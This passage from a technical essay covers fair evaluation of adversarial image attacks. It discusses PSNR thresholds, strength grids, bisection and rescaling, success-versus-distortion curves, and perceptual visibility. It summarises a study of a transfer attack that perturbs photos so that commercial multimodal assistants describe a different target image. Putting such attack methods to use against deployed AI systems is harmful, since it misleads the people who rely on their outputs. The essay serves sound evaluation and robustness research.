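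The uneven spacing probably did little harm in the study, because its distortion limit was very loose. Alecci and colleagues required an average SSIM of at least 0.4, where 1 means identical pictures. *RefSR-Adv* reports an SSIM of about 0.80 for pictures that PGD attacked with a limit of 16/255. Alecci and colleagues therefore probably selected settings high on the grid, where the steps are small.

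If adjacent settings on the grid differ by d decibels in PSNR, the selected setting can be up to d decibels above the threshold. On a grid that doubles the strength at each step, one attack could be right at the threshold while another is almost 6 dB above it, with about half the RMSE. On a 1 dB grid, the RMSEs differ by at most 12%.

### Three attacks at 30 dB

Take PGD, PGD with momentum and FGSM, with the RMSEs of 0.44, 0.75 and 1.00 times ε from the earlier comparison. Assume for now that these ratios stay constant. At 30 dB the RMSE may be at most 8.06 levels. On a grid of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, the average PSNRs are:

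| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.2 dB | 43.2 dB | 37.2 dB | 31.2 dB |
| PGD with momentum | 44.6 dB | 38.6 dB | 32.6 dB | 26.5 dB |
| FGSM | 42.1 dB | 36.1 dB | 30.1 dB | 24.0 dB |

The rule selects 16 for PGD and 8 for FGSM and the momentum attack. FGSM uses almost all the distortion the threshold allows, but the momentum attack's PSNR is 2.6 dB above the threshold. The momentum attack has an RMSE of 6 levels, compared with 8 for FGSM. If FGSM then performed slightly better, the grid alone could be the reason.

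A finer grid removes most of this difference:

| Attack | Doubling grid | Every whole level | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16, at 31.2 dB | 18, at 30.2 dB | 18.3, at 30.0 dB |
| PGD with momentum | 8, at 32.6 dB | 10, at 30.6 dB | 10.7, at 30.0 dB |
| FGSM | 8, at 30.1 dB | 8, at 30.1 dB | 8.06, at 30.0 dB |

Whole levels work well here because going from 8 to 9 lowers the PSNR by only 1.0 dB. They are coarser at stricter thresholds. At a 40 dB minimum, FGSM can change each value by at most 2.55 levels, so the largest usable whole level is 2, which gives 42.1 dB.

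Bisection starts from one setting that passes and one that fails, and tests the point halfway between them. On a decibel scale, halfway is the square root of their product. For the momentum attack the search goes as follows:

| Run | ε | PSNR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 29.6 dB | Fails, so go lower |
| 2 | 9.5 | 31.1 dB | Passes, so go higher |
| 3 | 10.4 | 30.3 dB | Passes, so go higher |
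| 4 | 10.8 | 29.9 dB | Fails, so go lower |
| 5 | 10.6 | 30.1 dB | Passes, so go higher |
| 6 | 10.7 | 30.03 dB | Passes |

Each run halves the remaining interval, so six runs narrow it from 6.02 dB to less than 0.1 dB. The random seed has to stay the same in every run, or chance differences between runs could make the search keep the wrong half.

Saving to an 8-bit file also rounds fractional changes to whole levels. A value that has moved by the full 10.7 levels is saved with a change of 11, so the PSNR can be slightly lower than it was before saving. With FGSM at a limit of 8.06, a full change is saved as 8. The evaluator should therefore run the bisection on PSNRs computed from saved files.

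### Ratios that change with ε

The constant ratios are only an approximation. *RefSR-Adv* measured the PSNR of attacked pictures at four pixel limits, using 50 iterations of PGD each time. For TTSR, one of the four picture-enlarging models it attacked, the results were:

| ε | PSNR | Cost of the last doubling | RMSE as a share of ε (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 46.52 dB | | 0.60 |
| 4/255 | 40.93 dB | 5.59 dB | 0.57 |
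| 8/255 | 35.71 dB | 5.22 dB | 0.52 |
| 16/255 | 30.99 dB | 4.72 dB | 0.45 |

The other three models follow the same pattern, and the last doubling lowers their PSNR by between 4.7 and 4.9 dB. This is probably because fewer colour values reach the limit in 50 iterations when the limit is larger.

For the momentum attack in the example, the ratio of 0.75 may therefore be too low at smaller limits, because Chen and colleagues measured it at a limit of 16/255. If the ratio rose as much between 16 and 8 levels as it did for TTSR, it would be 0.87 at 8 levels, and the PSNR would be 31.3 dB instead of 32.6 dB. The example is useful for planning a grid, but the measurements are still necessary.

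A changing ratio also affects a tempting shortcut. Under a constant ratio, one measurement is enough to calculate the right setting:

new ε = old ε · 10^((measured PSNR − threshold)/20)

For TTSR at 8/255 and a threshold of 30 dB, this gives 8 · 10^(5.71/20) ≈ 15.4 levels. Interpolating between the measurements at 8 and 16 levels suggests that the PSNR at that setting would be about 31.2 dB rather than 30 dB. Reapplying the formula to each new measurement brings the PSNR closer to the threshold, usually in fewer runs than bisection.

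### Iteration step size and number of iterations

The iteration step size α has nothing to do with the spacing of the grid, and a fine grid doesn't require a small α.

However, both α and the number of iterations affect PSNR. Suppose an attack takes ten steps of one level and never reaches its pixel limit. If the gradient keeps the same sign, every value moves by 10 levels, and the RMSE is 10. If the signs are random, the squared changes average 10, and the RMSE is √10 ≈ 3.2. The PSNRs are 28.1 and 38.1 dB, although the step size and number of steps are the same.

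With these settings no value can move by more than 10 levels, so limits of 16 and 32 produce the same attack. Making α a fixed fraction of ε, as Yao did, avoids this problem.

*RefSR-Adv* found that more iterations lower the PSNR even at a fixed ε. With ε = 8/255 on TTSR, the PSNR was 37.45 dB after 10 iterations, 36.06 after 30, 35.71 after 50 and 35.46 after 100. The RMSE rose by about 26% from 10 to 100 iterations. With a threshold of 36 dB, the same ε would pass after 30 iterations and fail after 50.

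These PSNRs may not be comparable with a threshold computed over all colour values. The published algorithm starts from random noise distributed uniformly between −ε and ε. At ε = 8/255, this noise has a PSNR of about 34.8 dB over all colour values, lower than all four measurements. The study may have computed PSNR on brightness alone, as is common in image upscaling research, which would explain the higher figures.

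Extra iterations do more than add distortion, though. The study measures damage as the fall in quality of the enlarged picture, also in decibels of PSNR. Comparing a short run at 8/255 with a longer run at half that limit gives:

| Model | 8/255, 10 iterations: PSNR of attacked picture | Damage | 4/255, 50 iterations: PSNR of attacked picture | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | 37.45 dB | 1.77 dB | 40.93 dB | 2.38 dB |
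| MASA | 38.62 dB | 2.08 dB | 42.38 dB | 3.07 dB |
| DATSR | 37.98 dB | 5.61 dB | 41.49 dB | 7.78 dB |
| SSMTF | 37.51 dB | 5.61 dB | 41.11 dB | 6.41 dB |

On all four models, the longer run did more damage with less distortion. Using the number of iterations as the strength parameter would therefore handicap the attack at the weak end of the grid. It is better to first find how many iterations the attack needs before its success levels off, and then vary ε. Matching PSNR can't make up for a difference in computing effort, so comparing an attack run for 10 iterations with one run for 50 partly measures that difference.

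### Rescaling or optimising within the limit

Instead of searching a grid, an evaluator can make each image meet the threshold exactly. One way is to run the attack to the end and then multiply the perturbation δ by a single factor. For a threshold of P decibels, the rescaled perturbation is

δ′ = δ · 10^((PSNR(δ) − P)/20)

If an image ends up at 28 dB and the threshold is 30 dB, multiplying every pixel change by 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79 brings the image to the threshold. Gesny and Giboulot scale their watermarks to 42 dB in this way.

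The other way is to keep the perturbation within the matching ℓ2 limit while the attack runs. On the 0 to 1 scale, the limit is r = √n · 10^(−P/20), as in the earlier conversion. With g as the gradient of the loss, each iteration takes a step and, if the result is too large, shrinks it back:

v = δₜ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

δₜ₊₁ = v · min(1, r / ‖v‖₂)

Here α is the ℓ2 length of a step, not a number of colour levels. The program then clips the picture to valid colours, which can only reduce the norm further.

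For a classifier that only sums weighted colour values, rescaling a perturbation to meet an ℓ2 limit works as well as running the attack within that limit, because the best direction is the same for small and large perturbations, apart from clipping. In a deep network, the best small perturbation may differ from a shrunken large one, and only an attack that works within the limit can search for it. Rescaling especially harms attacks that search for the smallest successful change, such as Carlini–Wagner, because shrinking that change even slightly can restore the correct classification.

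Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured a similar effect for a different limit. They studied attacks with a limit on the sum of all absolute changes and added a cap on the change to any single colour value. On 4,750 small colour pictures, they compared two ways of enforcing a cap of 16/255:

| Attack | Cap applied to the finished perturbation | Cap applied during the attack |
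|---|---|---|
| APGD (a version of PGD that adapts its step size) | 46.72% success | 92.21% success |
| FMN (searches for the smallest successful change) | 3.83% success | 91.94% success |

A small example shows why the difference is so large. Suppose the absolute changes may add up to 12 levels and each change is capped at 7. An attack run without the cap might finish with changes of 10 and 2. Cutting the 10 down to 7 afterward leaves a total of 9, so 3 levels go unused. An attack that accounts for the cap can use those 3 levels elsewhere.

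After each iteration, Shirian and colleagues find the nearest permitted perturbation by subtracting the same amount from the size of every change, setting any negative results to zero and then applying the cap. If an iteration produces changes of 10, 6, 3 and 1, subtracting 2 gives 8, 4, 1 and 0. The cap reduces the 8 to 7, and the total is exactly 12. The program finds the amount to subtract by bisection.

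Their results probably overstate the loss from rescaling to a PSNR. Cutting off the largest changes destroys much of a perturbation that depends on a few large ones, whereas rescaling shrinks all changes in proportion. A perturbation that needs to shrink by only 5% may lose very little. The evaluator still has to measure the success rate again after rescaling, because the earlier rate was for a stronger attack.

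Some methods adjust the final picture to a similarity limit or hold the error fixed throughout. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) generates corrupted pictures and moves those that are too distorted back towards the original. It mixes the original x with the corrupted picture x̂,

x_γ = (1 − γ) · x + γ · x̂

and looks for the largest γ that meets a limit based on SSIM. SSIM doesn't change in simple proportion to γ, so the method fits a quadratic curve to several values. For PSNR no curve is necessary, since the RMSE is exactly γ times that of the full change. A mixture of two valid pictures is also always valid, so clipping isn't a concern when the perturbation shrinks.

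A benchmark from Moscow State University (MSU) includes an attack called MADC that raises a quality model's score while keeping the mean squared error fixed. Each iteration removes the part of the step that would change the error, then makes small corrections until the error is within 0.04 squared colour levels of its target. At a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the mean squared error is 65, so this tolerance changes the ratio by less than 0.01 dB. The same tolerance allows a deviation of about 0.25 dB at 50 dB, where the mean squared error is only 0.65.

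Rescaling works for FGSM, filters and noise, which have no iterations in which to enforce a limit. For PGD, working within the ℓ2 limit usually gives a stronger attack, but an ℓ2 limit alone can change the kind of attack because it allows large changes in a few places. To keep the original pixel limit as well, the program can clip v to between −ε and ε before shrinking it. Both methods also keep each image at or above the threshold, whereas a shared ε only ensures that the average meets it. An evaluator who uses either method for one attack should therefore require every image to meet the threshold in all the other attacks too.

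Another option is to match two attacks image by image. Attacks with equal limits may use different shares of them, so Shirian and colleagues recorded the total change each successful capped attack had used and gave the uncapped attack exactly that amount on the same image. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% to almost 100% of these images, but these are not overall success rates because the test included only images on which the capped attack had already succeeded.

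Matching the sum of absolute changes did not match PSNR. In the test with APGD on ImageNet photographs, the capped attack spread its changes over many more colour values. Its PSNR, calculated from the study's medians, was about 9 dB higher than that of the uncapped attack with the same total change. An evaluator can match PSNR exactly by using the same image-by-image method with ℓ2 norms.

### Selecting by success as well as distortion

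Published studies often let the success rate influence the choice of setting. Alecci and colleagues chose the setting with the highest success rate on the attacker's own model among those that met their SSIM limit, rather than the strongest setting. They then attacked sets of 300 pictures that the model had classified correctly and tried each set on 24 classifiers. The choice of setting therefore didn't depend on results against the other classifiers, which suits a transfer attack because the attacker can't test on the target beforehand.

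The two rules agree as long as success always rises with distortion. If success peaks at a weaker setting, choosing the most successful setting gives the attack its best chance, but that setting may have done well partly by luck. With 100 calibration images and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best of ten equally good settings would look about 8 points better than it is. The overestimate should be smaller in practice because all settings use the same images, but the final success rate still has to be measured on new images.

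Alecci and colleagues also found that a single setting doesn't suit all pictures. When the attacker's model was trained on far more pictures of one class than of the other, attacks on the larger class needed more distortion, so they recommend tuning the strength separately for each class. Each class should then meet the PSNR threshold on its own, so that low distortion in one can't offset high distortion in the other.

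Shirian and colleagues worked in the opposite direction and looked for the weakest permitted peak that kept most of the success. Their grid had caps of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 levels, plus no cap at all. For each attack and model, they selected the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the success without a cap. They fixed these choices before running any further tests, then checked how the results would have changed with a different percentage:

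| Share of success to keep | Median cap, ordinary models | Median cap, models trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8/255 | 32/255 |
| 95% | 8/255 | 64/255 |
| 99% | 32/255 | No cap |

The medians for ordinary models are the same at 90% and 95%, but many of the individual settings differ. Of the 18 combinations of attack and model, ten had a tighter cap at 90% than at 95%, and 16 had a looser one at 99%.

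Loosening the cap also did not always raise the success rate. On one ImageNet classifier, APGD succeeded on 67.25% of pictures with a cap of 4/255, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 and 63.50% without a cap. The rule selected 4/255 because its success rate was higher than the rate without a cap, although it was only 85% of the best rate on the grid. The uncapped attack could have used any perturbation that meets the cap, so it failed to find some that would have worked.

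When an attack's success rate falls as ε rises, more search narrows the gap. In a test on another classifier, APGD's success rate was 4 percentage points higher with a cap of 64/255 than without a cap after one run, and 2 points higher with the best of five runs. An evaluator who sees such a fall should therefore give the attack more runs or iterations before considering a weaker setting.

For one set of sample pictures, Dai and colleagues also set each attack's ε so that the attack succeeded about half the time. This method compares how much distortion attacks need to reach the same success rate, while a minimum PSNR compares their success at a given distortion.

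The check by Shirian and colleagues is easy to adapt to PSNR. The calibration results already cover every setting on the grid, so the evaluator can repeat the selection at 29 and 31 dB without rerunning any attack on the calibration images. Only newly selected settings need to be run on the test images. Selection from a coarse grid is particularly sensitive to changes in the threshold. In the example with three attacks, raising the threshold from 30.0 to 30.1 dB on the doubling grid would cut FGSM's limit from 8 to 4 levels, because its PSNR at 8 levels is 30.07 dB, while PGD and the momentum attack would keep their settings. With bisection, the same increase would lower all three limits by about 1%.

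## Attack success against distortion: one threshold or a whole curve

Testing each attack over a grid of strengths gives an average PSNR and a success rate for every setting. When plotted, these points form a curve for each attack, and success usually rises as PSNR falls. Comparing attacks at a PSNR threshold uses only one point from each curve. That is enough to rank two attacks if one curve lies above the other everywhere, because the same attack then wins at every threshold. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold.

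### Crossing curves

Suppose two attacks have these success rates:

| Average PSNR | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 38 dB | 15% | 4% |
| 36 dB | 22% | 8% |
| 34 dB | 31% | 19% |
| 32 dB | 40% | 34% |
| 30 dB | 48% | 52% |
| 28 dB | 55% | 70% |
| 26 dB | 61% | 84% |

A leads by 6 percentage points with a minimum of 32 dB, but B leads by 4 with a minimum of 30 dB. The curves cross at about 30.8 dB, where both attacks succeed about 45% of the time. Two careful evaluators could therefore publish opposite rankings from the same data. The full table is more useful because it shows that A is better when only small changes are allowed and B is better when larger ones are.

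Small test sets can also make the curves cross by chance. With only 100 images, the lead on either side of the crossing would mean little, but using 1,000 images reduces the standard error there from about 5 percentage points to 1.6.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave an early account of the problem in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to know why studies with correct results sometimes rank the same attacks differently. They compared the Basic Iterative Method, an iterative form of FGSM much like PGD, with a version that adds momentum. On CIFAR-10, the momentum attack succeeded more often at small distortions and the basic method at larger ones. The curves of success against ℓ2 norm cross near 100% success, so the basic method's lead beyond the crossing must be small, but a study that samples only distortions in that range would still rank it first.

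Wu and colleagues also surveyed papers on attacks and found that most compare methods at single points rather than over whole curves. Papers that plot curves often don't summarize them with a number, so readers have to judge crossing curves by eye.

### Comparing areas

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose comparing the areas under the curves. The evaluator chooses a range of distortion, divides it into equal intervals, and tries several parameter settings in each. The best result in each interval becomes a point on the curve. A smooth function then joins the points, and the area beneath it is the attack's score.

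Taking the best setting in each interval assumes the attacker can test settings beforehand to find which one works best at each level of distortion. An attack with more adjustable parameters has more chances to do well by luck, so each attack should get the same number of trials.

Wu and colleagues found that the smooth function sometimes went below 0% or above 100% when it was a polynomial below the fifth order. They recommend straight lines between the points when there are five intervals or fewer. Straight lines are also sensible for longer grids, since they never leave the range of the measured rates.

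An area still depends on where the range begins and ends. It also depends on the horizontal axis. With straight lines between the points in the constructed example, and each area divided by the width of its range to give an average success rate, the results are:

| Range | Axis | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 26 dB | Decibels | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| 38 to 26 dB | RMSE | 44.2% | 47.6% |
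| 38 to 30 dB | Decibels | 31.1% | 22.3% |
| 34 to 26 dB | Decibels | 47.3% | 51.9% |

The first two rows use the same measurements over the same range but give different winners. On a decibel axis, each doubling of the RMSE has the same width. On an RMSE axis, the step from 4 to 8 levels is 4 units wide and the step from 8 to 16 is 8 units wide, so strong settings count for more. An axis in ε has the same effect when the RMSE is proportional to ε.

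On MNIST, Wu and colleagues used ℓ2 norms from 0 to 3. For a 28 by 28 picture, a norm of 3 is a PSNR of 20 · log₁₀(28/3) ≈ 19.4 dB, and a norm of 1.5 is 25.4 dB. Half of the axis therefore covers these 6 dB. Everything above 30 dB takes up only the first 30% of the axis, so an attack that excels at small distortions can gain little there.

A decibel axis has no natural starting point because an unchanged picture has infinite PSNR, so the evaluator has to choose an upper limit. Raising that limit adds thresholds at which most attacks rarely succeed. The area under the curve is therefore a weighted average of success rates across thresholds, with weights that depend on the chosen range and axis. The area is most useful when the evaluator doesn't know how much distortion an attacker could add without being caught. When the application suggests a limit, the success rate at that limit is easier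 to interpret, and the curve can be included to show how much the result depends on that choice.

### Does better transfer require more distortion?

Comparing transfer attacks at a single pixel limit can hide differences in how visibly they alter images. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 transfer attacks at the same limit. By five measures of image similarity, almost all of them altered images more noticeably than plain PGD did. The paper concluded that stealth "may be at odds with transferability" and that a shared pixel limit is not enough for a fair comparison.

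Dai and colleagues attribute the conflict to holding ε fixed. They took 1,000 images from a standard set of ImageNet-like photographs, computed attacks on ResNet-50, and tested the attacked images on seven other models, four of them transformer-based. For five of the attacks, they varied ε from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted the full curves.

At 16/255, their results for seven attacks were:

| Attack | Average PSNR | Success, all eight models | Success on the seven others (computed) |
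|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.6 dB | 32.0% | 22.3% |
| MI-FGSM (PGD with momentum) | 26.9 dB | 42.9% | 34.7% |
| MDCSMI | 25.6 dB | 46.7% | 39.0% |
| DIM | 26.9 dB | 57.1% | 50.9% |
| GRA | 26.6 dB | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| MDCSMEF | 28.1 dB | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| OPS | 26.2 dB | 96.1% | 95.5% |

The published rates are averages that include ResNet-50, whose gradients the attacker has. The last column leaves out ResNet-50, assuming that every attack fooled it on every image. The order stays the same, but PGD's rate falls by almost 10 points and OPS's by less than 1. The published average therefore makes attacks that transfer poorly look better than they are.

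PGD has the highest PSNR of the seven attacks and the lowest success rate, 32%, as the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues would suggest. But Dai and colleagues report that stronger attacks reach the same success rate at much smaller pixel limits, and that their images are then closer to the originals than PGD's are.

The printed numbers confirm this for at least one attack. MDCSMEF needed a limit of 6/255 to succeed 50.1% of the time, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 32.6 dB. It therefore succeeded far more often than PGD, with a PSNR at least 4 dB higher. MI-FGSM needed a limit of 22/255 to succeed 49.8% of the time. If its RMSE stays the same share of ε, its PSNR at that limit is about 24.2 dB, more than 8 dB below MDCSMEF's minimum.

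Both groups are right about the comparison they made. When every attack runs at 16/255, OPS distorts pictures more than PGD does, but the stronger attack usually needs less distortion to reach a given success rate. Dai and colleagues show that a better attack can move the whole curve, although within any single attack a smaller ε still gives a cleaner picture and fewer successes.

Comparing two attacks at equal success also requires a success rate that both reach. OPS succeeds 96% of the time at 16/255, so an attack that stays well below that rate even at 32/255 can be compared with OPS only at lower success rates.

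How strongly attack success conflicts with image quality at a fixed ε also depends on the measure of distortion. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success and PSNR is only about −0.4 (computed), and MDCSMEF comes second on both. FID gets worse with every increase in success, from 40.9 for PGD to 143.2 for OPS. Unlike PSNR, FID depends on a neural network, since it compares two sets of pictures by the features that an Inception network extracts from them. An attack that disrupts the features of many networks is likely to disrupt Inception's too, so FID may partly measure the attack's success.

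*SCOOTER* (2025) uses human ratings of unrestricted attacks, which have no norm limit and may, for example, use an image generator to alter a picture. For each attack, it compared how imperceptible people found the changes to each picture with how many models the picture fooled. The correlations were mostly close to zero, and their sign differed between attacks. This fits the view that transfer doesn't require visible changes. But the test compares different pictures from the same attack, so it gives little evidence about what happens to one picture as the attack gets stronger.

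### Large differences at nearly equal PSNR

In the earlier experiment with a fixed RMSE, attacks that differed only in their optimiser had nearly the same transfer success. Success rates in the table above differ much more, by more than distortion can explain. MI-FGSM, DIM and GRA have PSNRs within 0.3 dB of one another, but their success rates are 42.9%, 57.1% and 74.7%. MDCSMEF's PSNR is 0.5 dB lower than PGD's, and it succeeds two and a half times as often.

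The stronger attacks compute more useful gradient directions from the source model. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so the perturbation can't depend on details that disappear when the image shifts slightly. MDCSMEF averages the gradients at several points near the current image.

Computing several gradients per iteration takes more computation, and Zhao and colleagues found that earlier comparisons were misleading because the attacks used unequal amounts of it. Several newer attacks average over many altered copies of the image, but their developers had compared them with DIM running on a single copy. When every attack used the same number of copies, DIM outperformed all the later attacks of its type. Zhao and colleagues also found that extra iterations can reduce transfer for momentum-based attacks, so they recommend plotting success against the number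 of iterations.

Plotting success rate against PSNR also helps when a modified attack has a slightly lower success rate and a higher PSNR. Dai and colleagues' modification, which keeps fewer colour values at the limit, lowered the success rate of OPS at ε = 16/255 from 96.1% to 95.7% and raised its PSNR from 26.2 to 27.0 dB. Lowering ε to about 14.6/255 for the original attack would also raise its PSNR by about 0.8 dB, and might reduce success no more than the modification did. Comparing the two versions at a single ε can't rule this out, so Dai and colleagues varied ε for both, and the modified version did better over most of the range.

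They chose the strength of the modification separately for each attack, using the same 1,000 images on which they report the results, so the gains are probably a little smaller on new images.

### Steep curves

When the curve is steep, a small change in the threshold can change the success rate a lot. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests a targeted transfer attack, FRA-Attack, on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack uses three public CLIP models to perturb a photograph so that a commercial model describes it as if it were a different, target photograph. The commercial model then describes both the attacked photograph and the target, and GPT-4o rates how similar the descriptions are. A rating above 0.5 counts as a success.

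The average success rates over the three commercial models, on 100 pairs of photographs, were:

| Pixel limit | Lowest possible PSNR | Success | Gain per decibel since the previous row (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 4.0% | |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 28.3% | 4.0 points |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 60.0% | 5.3 points |
| 32/255 | 18.0 dB | 80.0% | 3.3 points |

The last column assumes that each doubling of ε lowers the PSNR by 6.02 dB. The PSNR often falls by less, which makes the curve even steeper.

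How well the attack appears to work depends on which row is reported. It succeeds in 12 of 300 attempts in the first row and in four out of five in the last, where the pictures are badly distorted. A result at one threshold is still valid for that level of distortion, but the evaluator should report the neighbouring points beside it. A coarse strength grid could also lower the measured success rate here by about 10 percentage points if the selected setting is 2 dB above the threshold.

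The slope also helps in interpreting differences between attacks. In a larger test on 1,000 pairs at 16/255, FRA-Attack averaged 57.4% on the same three models, and M-Attack-V2, the best earlier method, averaged 50.0%. At 5.3 points per decibel, that 7.4-point gap corresponds to about 1.4 dB, or an RMSE about 17% higher. The two attacks use different optimisers, and attacks at the same pixel limit can easily differ by that much in PSNR. Attributing the gain entirely to better directions would require comparing the two at equal PSNR.

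Yuan and colleagues show that FRA-Attack is ahead at all four pixel limits and that its lead tends to grow with ε. The choice of pixel limit therefore affects the size of the lead but not the ranking of these curves.

More iterations raised success almost as much as a larger limit. At 16/255, success was 29.0% after 50 iterations, 48.7% after 100, 60.0% after 300 and 62.3% after 500. With only 50 iterations, the attack at 16/255 succeeded about as often as the full attack at 8/255.

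Success rates also differ widely between models, which the average doesn't show. In the larger test, the attack succeeded on 44.5% of pairs for GPT-5.4, 50.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each model has its own curve, so one model may resist most attacks at a threshold where another does not.

### Flat curves

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, found that attack strength had almost no effect on success. They ran seven attacks on seven image classifiers, using four collections of medical images and limits on pixel change from 2/255 to 32/255. Over that whole range, success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for transfer between convolutional networks, and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transfer between vision transformers. The correlation between success and PSNR over all 3,500 combinations was −0.04. They conclude that success and distortion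 are largely independent.

The set-up offers a simpler explanation. Curl and colleagues used models trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and did not train them further on the medical images, so the models never learned to tell types of tissue or skin lesion apart. The study counts every wrong answer after the attack as a success, so its successes probably include many images that the models already got wrong. Random guessing among nine types of tissue would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack.

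If a share b of the answers was wrong beforehand and stays wrong, the attack's success on the remaining images is

(measured rate − b) / (1 − b)

Suppose b is 75% for the convolutional networks. The rise from 75.5% to 79.0% would then mean that success on images the models had got right increased eightfold, from 2% to 16%, even though the line would look nearly flat.

The results for individual attacks support the same conclusion. Every method except an ensemble attack, from simple FGSM to the most elaborate momentum attack, had a transfer success rate between 80.5% and 81.4%. The seven attacks that Dai and colleagues tested ranged from 32% to 96%. The ensemble attack reached 92.3%, but it combined gradients from all the source models in a family, and these were also the targets. It therefore probably had access to the gradients of the models it was meant to transfer to.

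Two common methods keep mistakes the model made before the attack out of the success rate. Yao ran 64 attacks at 2/255 but excluded 14 because the detector already gave the attacker's chosen label. Counting those 14 as successes would have given a rate of 22% with no change to the images. Warnecke and Rieck instead count a success when the model's answer changes, so the rate is zero at zero distortion. This method has a small flaw, because it also counts wrong answers that become right.

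An easy check for any curve is to measure the error rate on unattacked pictures. If it is close to the success rate at the weakest setting, the flat part of the curve is little evidence about the attack, and a PSNR threshold can't fix that. If it is close to zero, the attack already works at the weakest setting, and the grid starts at too strong a setting. The success rate at a threshold is then valid and hardly depends on the exact decibel value, but it can't distinguish good attacks from very good ones.

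### Fixing success and comparing PSNR

When most attacks succeed nearly every time, it is more informative to compare the PSNR each attack needs for the same success rate than to compare success rates at one PSNR. On the graph, this means reading across at one height instead of up from one threshold. If success always rises with distortion and the curves don't cross, both readings rank the attacks the same way. This is why Warnecke and Rieck's two comparisons of edge filters with noise could be expected to agree.

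*PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used this design for attacks with full access to the model. Its attack changes PGD in two ways. The step size grows steadily from near zero, so that the steps add up to ε over the full run. The attack also stops as soon as the picture, rounded to whole colour levels, differs from the original and fools the model.

With ε at 8 levels and 100 iterations, the largest possible change after t iterations is 8 · t(t + 1)/10,100 levels. This first exceeds half a level at the 25th iteration, so no change can survive rounding before then. On ResNet-50, the attack stopped after 34 iterations on average, when no colour value could have changed by more than about 0.94 levels. The saved pictures therefore differ from the originals by at most one level per colour value, although the nominal limit was eight.

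Li and colleagues compared their attack on ResNet-50 with three others that aim to be imperceptible:

| Attack | Success | PSNR | RMSE in levels (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop (removes fine detail) | 96.8% | 41.9 dB | 2.05 |
| SSAH (changes mainly fine detail) | 99.7% | 43.7 dB | 1.66 |
| PerC-AL (limits visible colour differences) | 98.8% | 46.4 dB | 1.23 |
| PGD-Imp | 100.0% | 52.9 dB | 0.58 |

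A threshold of 40 dB would show four attacks with success rates within about 3 points of each other, even though their PSNRs differ by up to 11 dB. On another network, VGG-19, the success rates were less even, and SSAH succeeded only 85.5% of the time. But PGD-Imp had both a higher success rate and a higher PSNR than SSAH there, so the unequal success rates don't affect which of the two is better.

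The comparison is somewhat uneven because the three other attacks ran at their default settings and were not tuned to find the smallest change that would still work. Plain PGD with a limit of two levels also reached 100% on ResNet-50, at 44.0 dB, slightly above SSAH. Adding only the early stop raised PGD to 47.8 dB, adding only the growing steps raised it to 47.0 dB, and adding both raised it to 53.3 dB. A fair test would also allow early stopping in other iterative attacks.

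Li and colleagues designed an attack that seeks a small change for each image. One run of such a minimum-distortion attack can produce a whole curve, because the evaluator records the PSNR at which each image first fools the model. Suppose five images do so at 55, 52, 49, 43 and 36 dB. With a minimum of 50 dB, two of the five attacks succeed, a rate of 40%. The rate is 80% with a minimum of 40 dB and 100% with 30 dB. Because the minimum applies to each image, the evaluator can't mix these rates with results for an average PSNR. The rates also depend on how well the attack searches, since a better attack might have fooled the same image at a higher PSNR.

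Wu and colleagues describe attacks that use only a model's final answer. These attacks start with a heavily altered picture that already fools the model, then reduce the alteration through repeated queries. Their success rate stays near 100% throughout, so the useful curve shows distortion against the number of queries. Other query attacks also use the model's confidence. Their success rate, distortion and number of queries all vary, so the evaluator has to hold one constant to compare the other two.

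The choice of success rate in a reversed comparison matters as much as the choice of threshold. Near 100%, the result depends heavily on the few hardest images, while at 50% it reflects more typical ones. The result also depends on which model the attack has to fool. PGD-Imp stops just after the attacked model misclassifies the image, and another model may still classify it correctly. A PSNR of 53 dB at full success on one model therefore can't be compared with the 28.1 dB of MDCSMEF, which has to fool models without access to their gradients.

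## Whether perturbations with equal PSNR are equally visible

Perturbations with equal PSNR can differ in how visible they are. If an attack changes every colour value by 8 levels, the mean squared error is 64 and the PSNR is 30.07 dB. If it changes 1% of the picture by 80 levels and leaves the rest unchanged, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 80² = 64, so the PSNR is the same. Both attacks therefore meet a 30 dB minimum. In a 224 by 224 picture, 1% is about 500 pixels, enough for a 22 by 22 square. Almost anyone would notice such a square against a clear sky, while the faint change to the whole picture could easily go unnoticed.

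### What the formula leaves out

PSNR depends on how large the changes are but not on how they are arranged. Moving them to other pixels or reversing their signs leaves the PSNR the same, as long as no pixel values are clipped. If every pixel rises by 8 levels, the picture becomes a little brighter, which is hard to tell without the original. If each pixel rises or falls by 8 levels at random, the picture looks grainy.

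Visibility also depends on how fine the pattern is. People see patterns best when they repeat a few times per degree of the visual field, and less well when they are much finer or broader. The same perturbation can therefore appear or disappear with viewing distance. If someone looks at a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from four times its height, one degree covers about 4 × 512 × tan 1° ≈ 36 pixels. A pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next then repeats 18 times per degree and is hard to see, while one that repeats every eight pixels does so 4.5 times per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive. Both patterns have the same PSNR if their changes are equally large.

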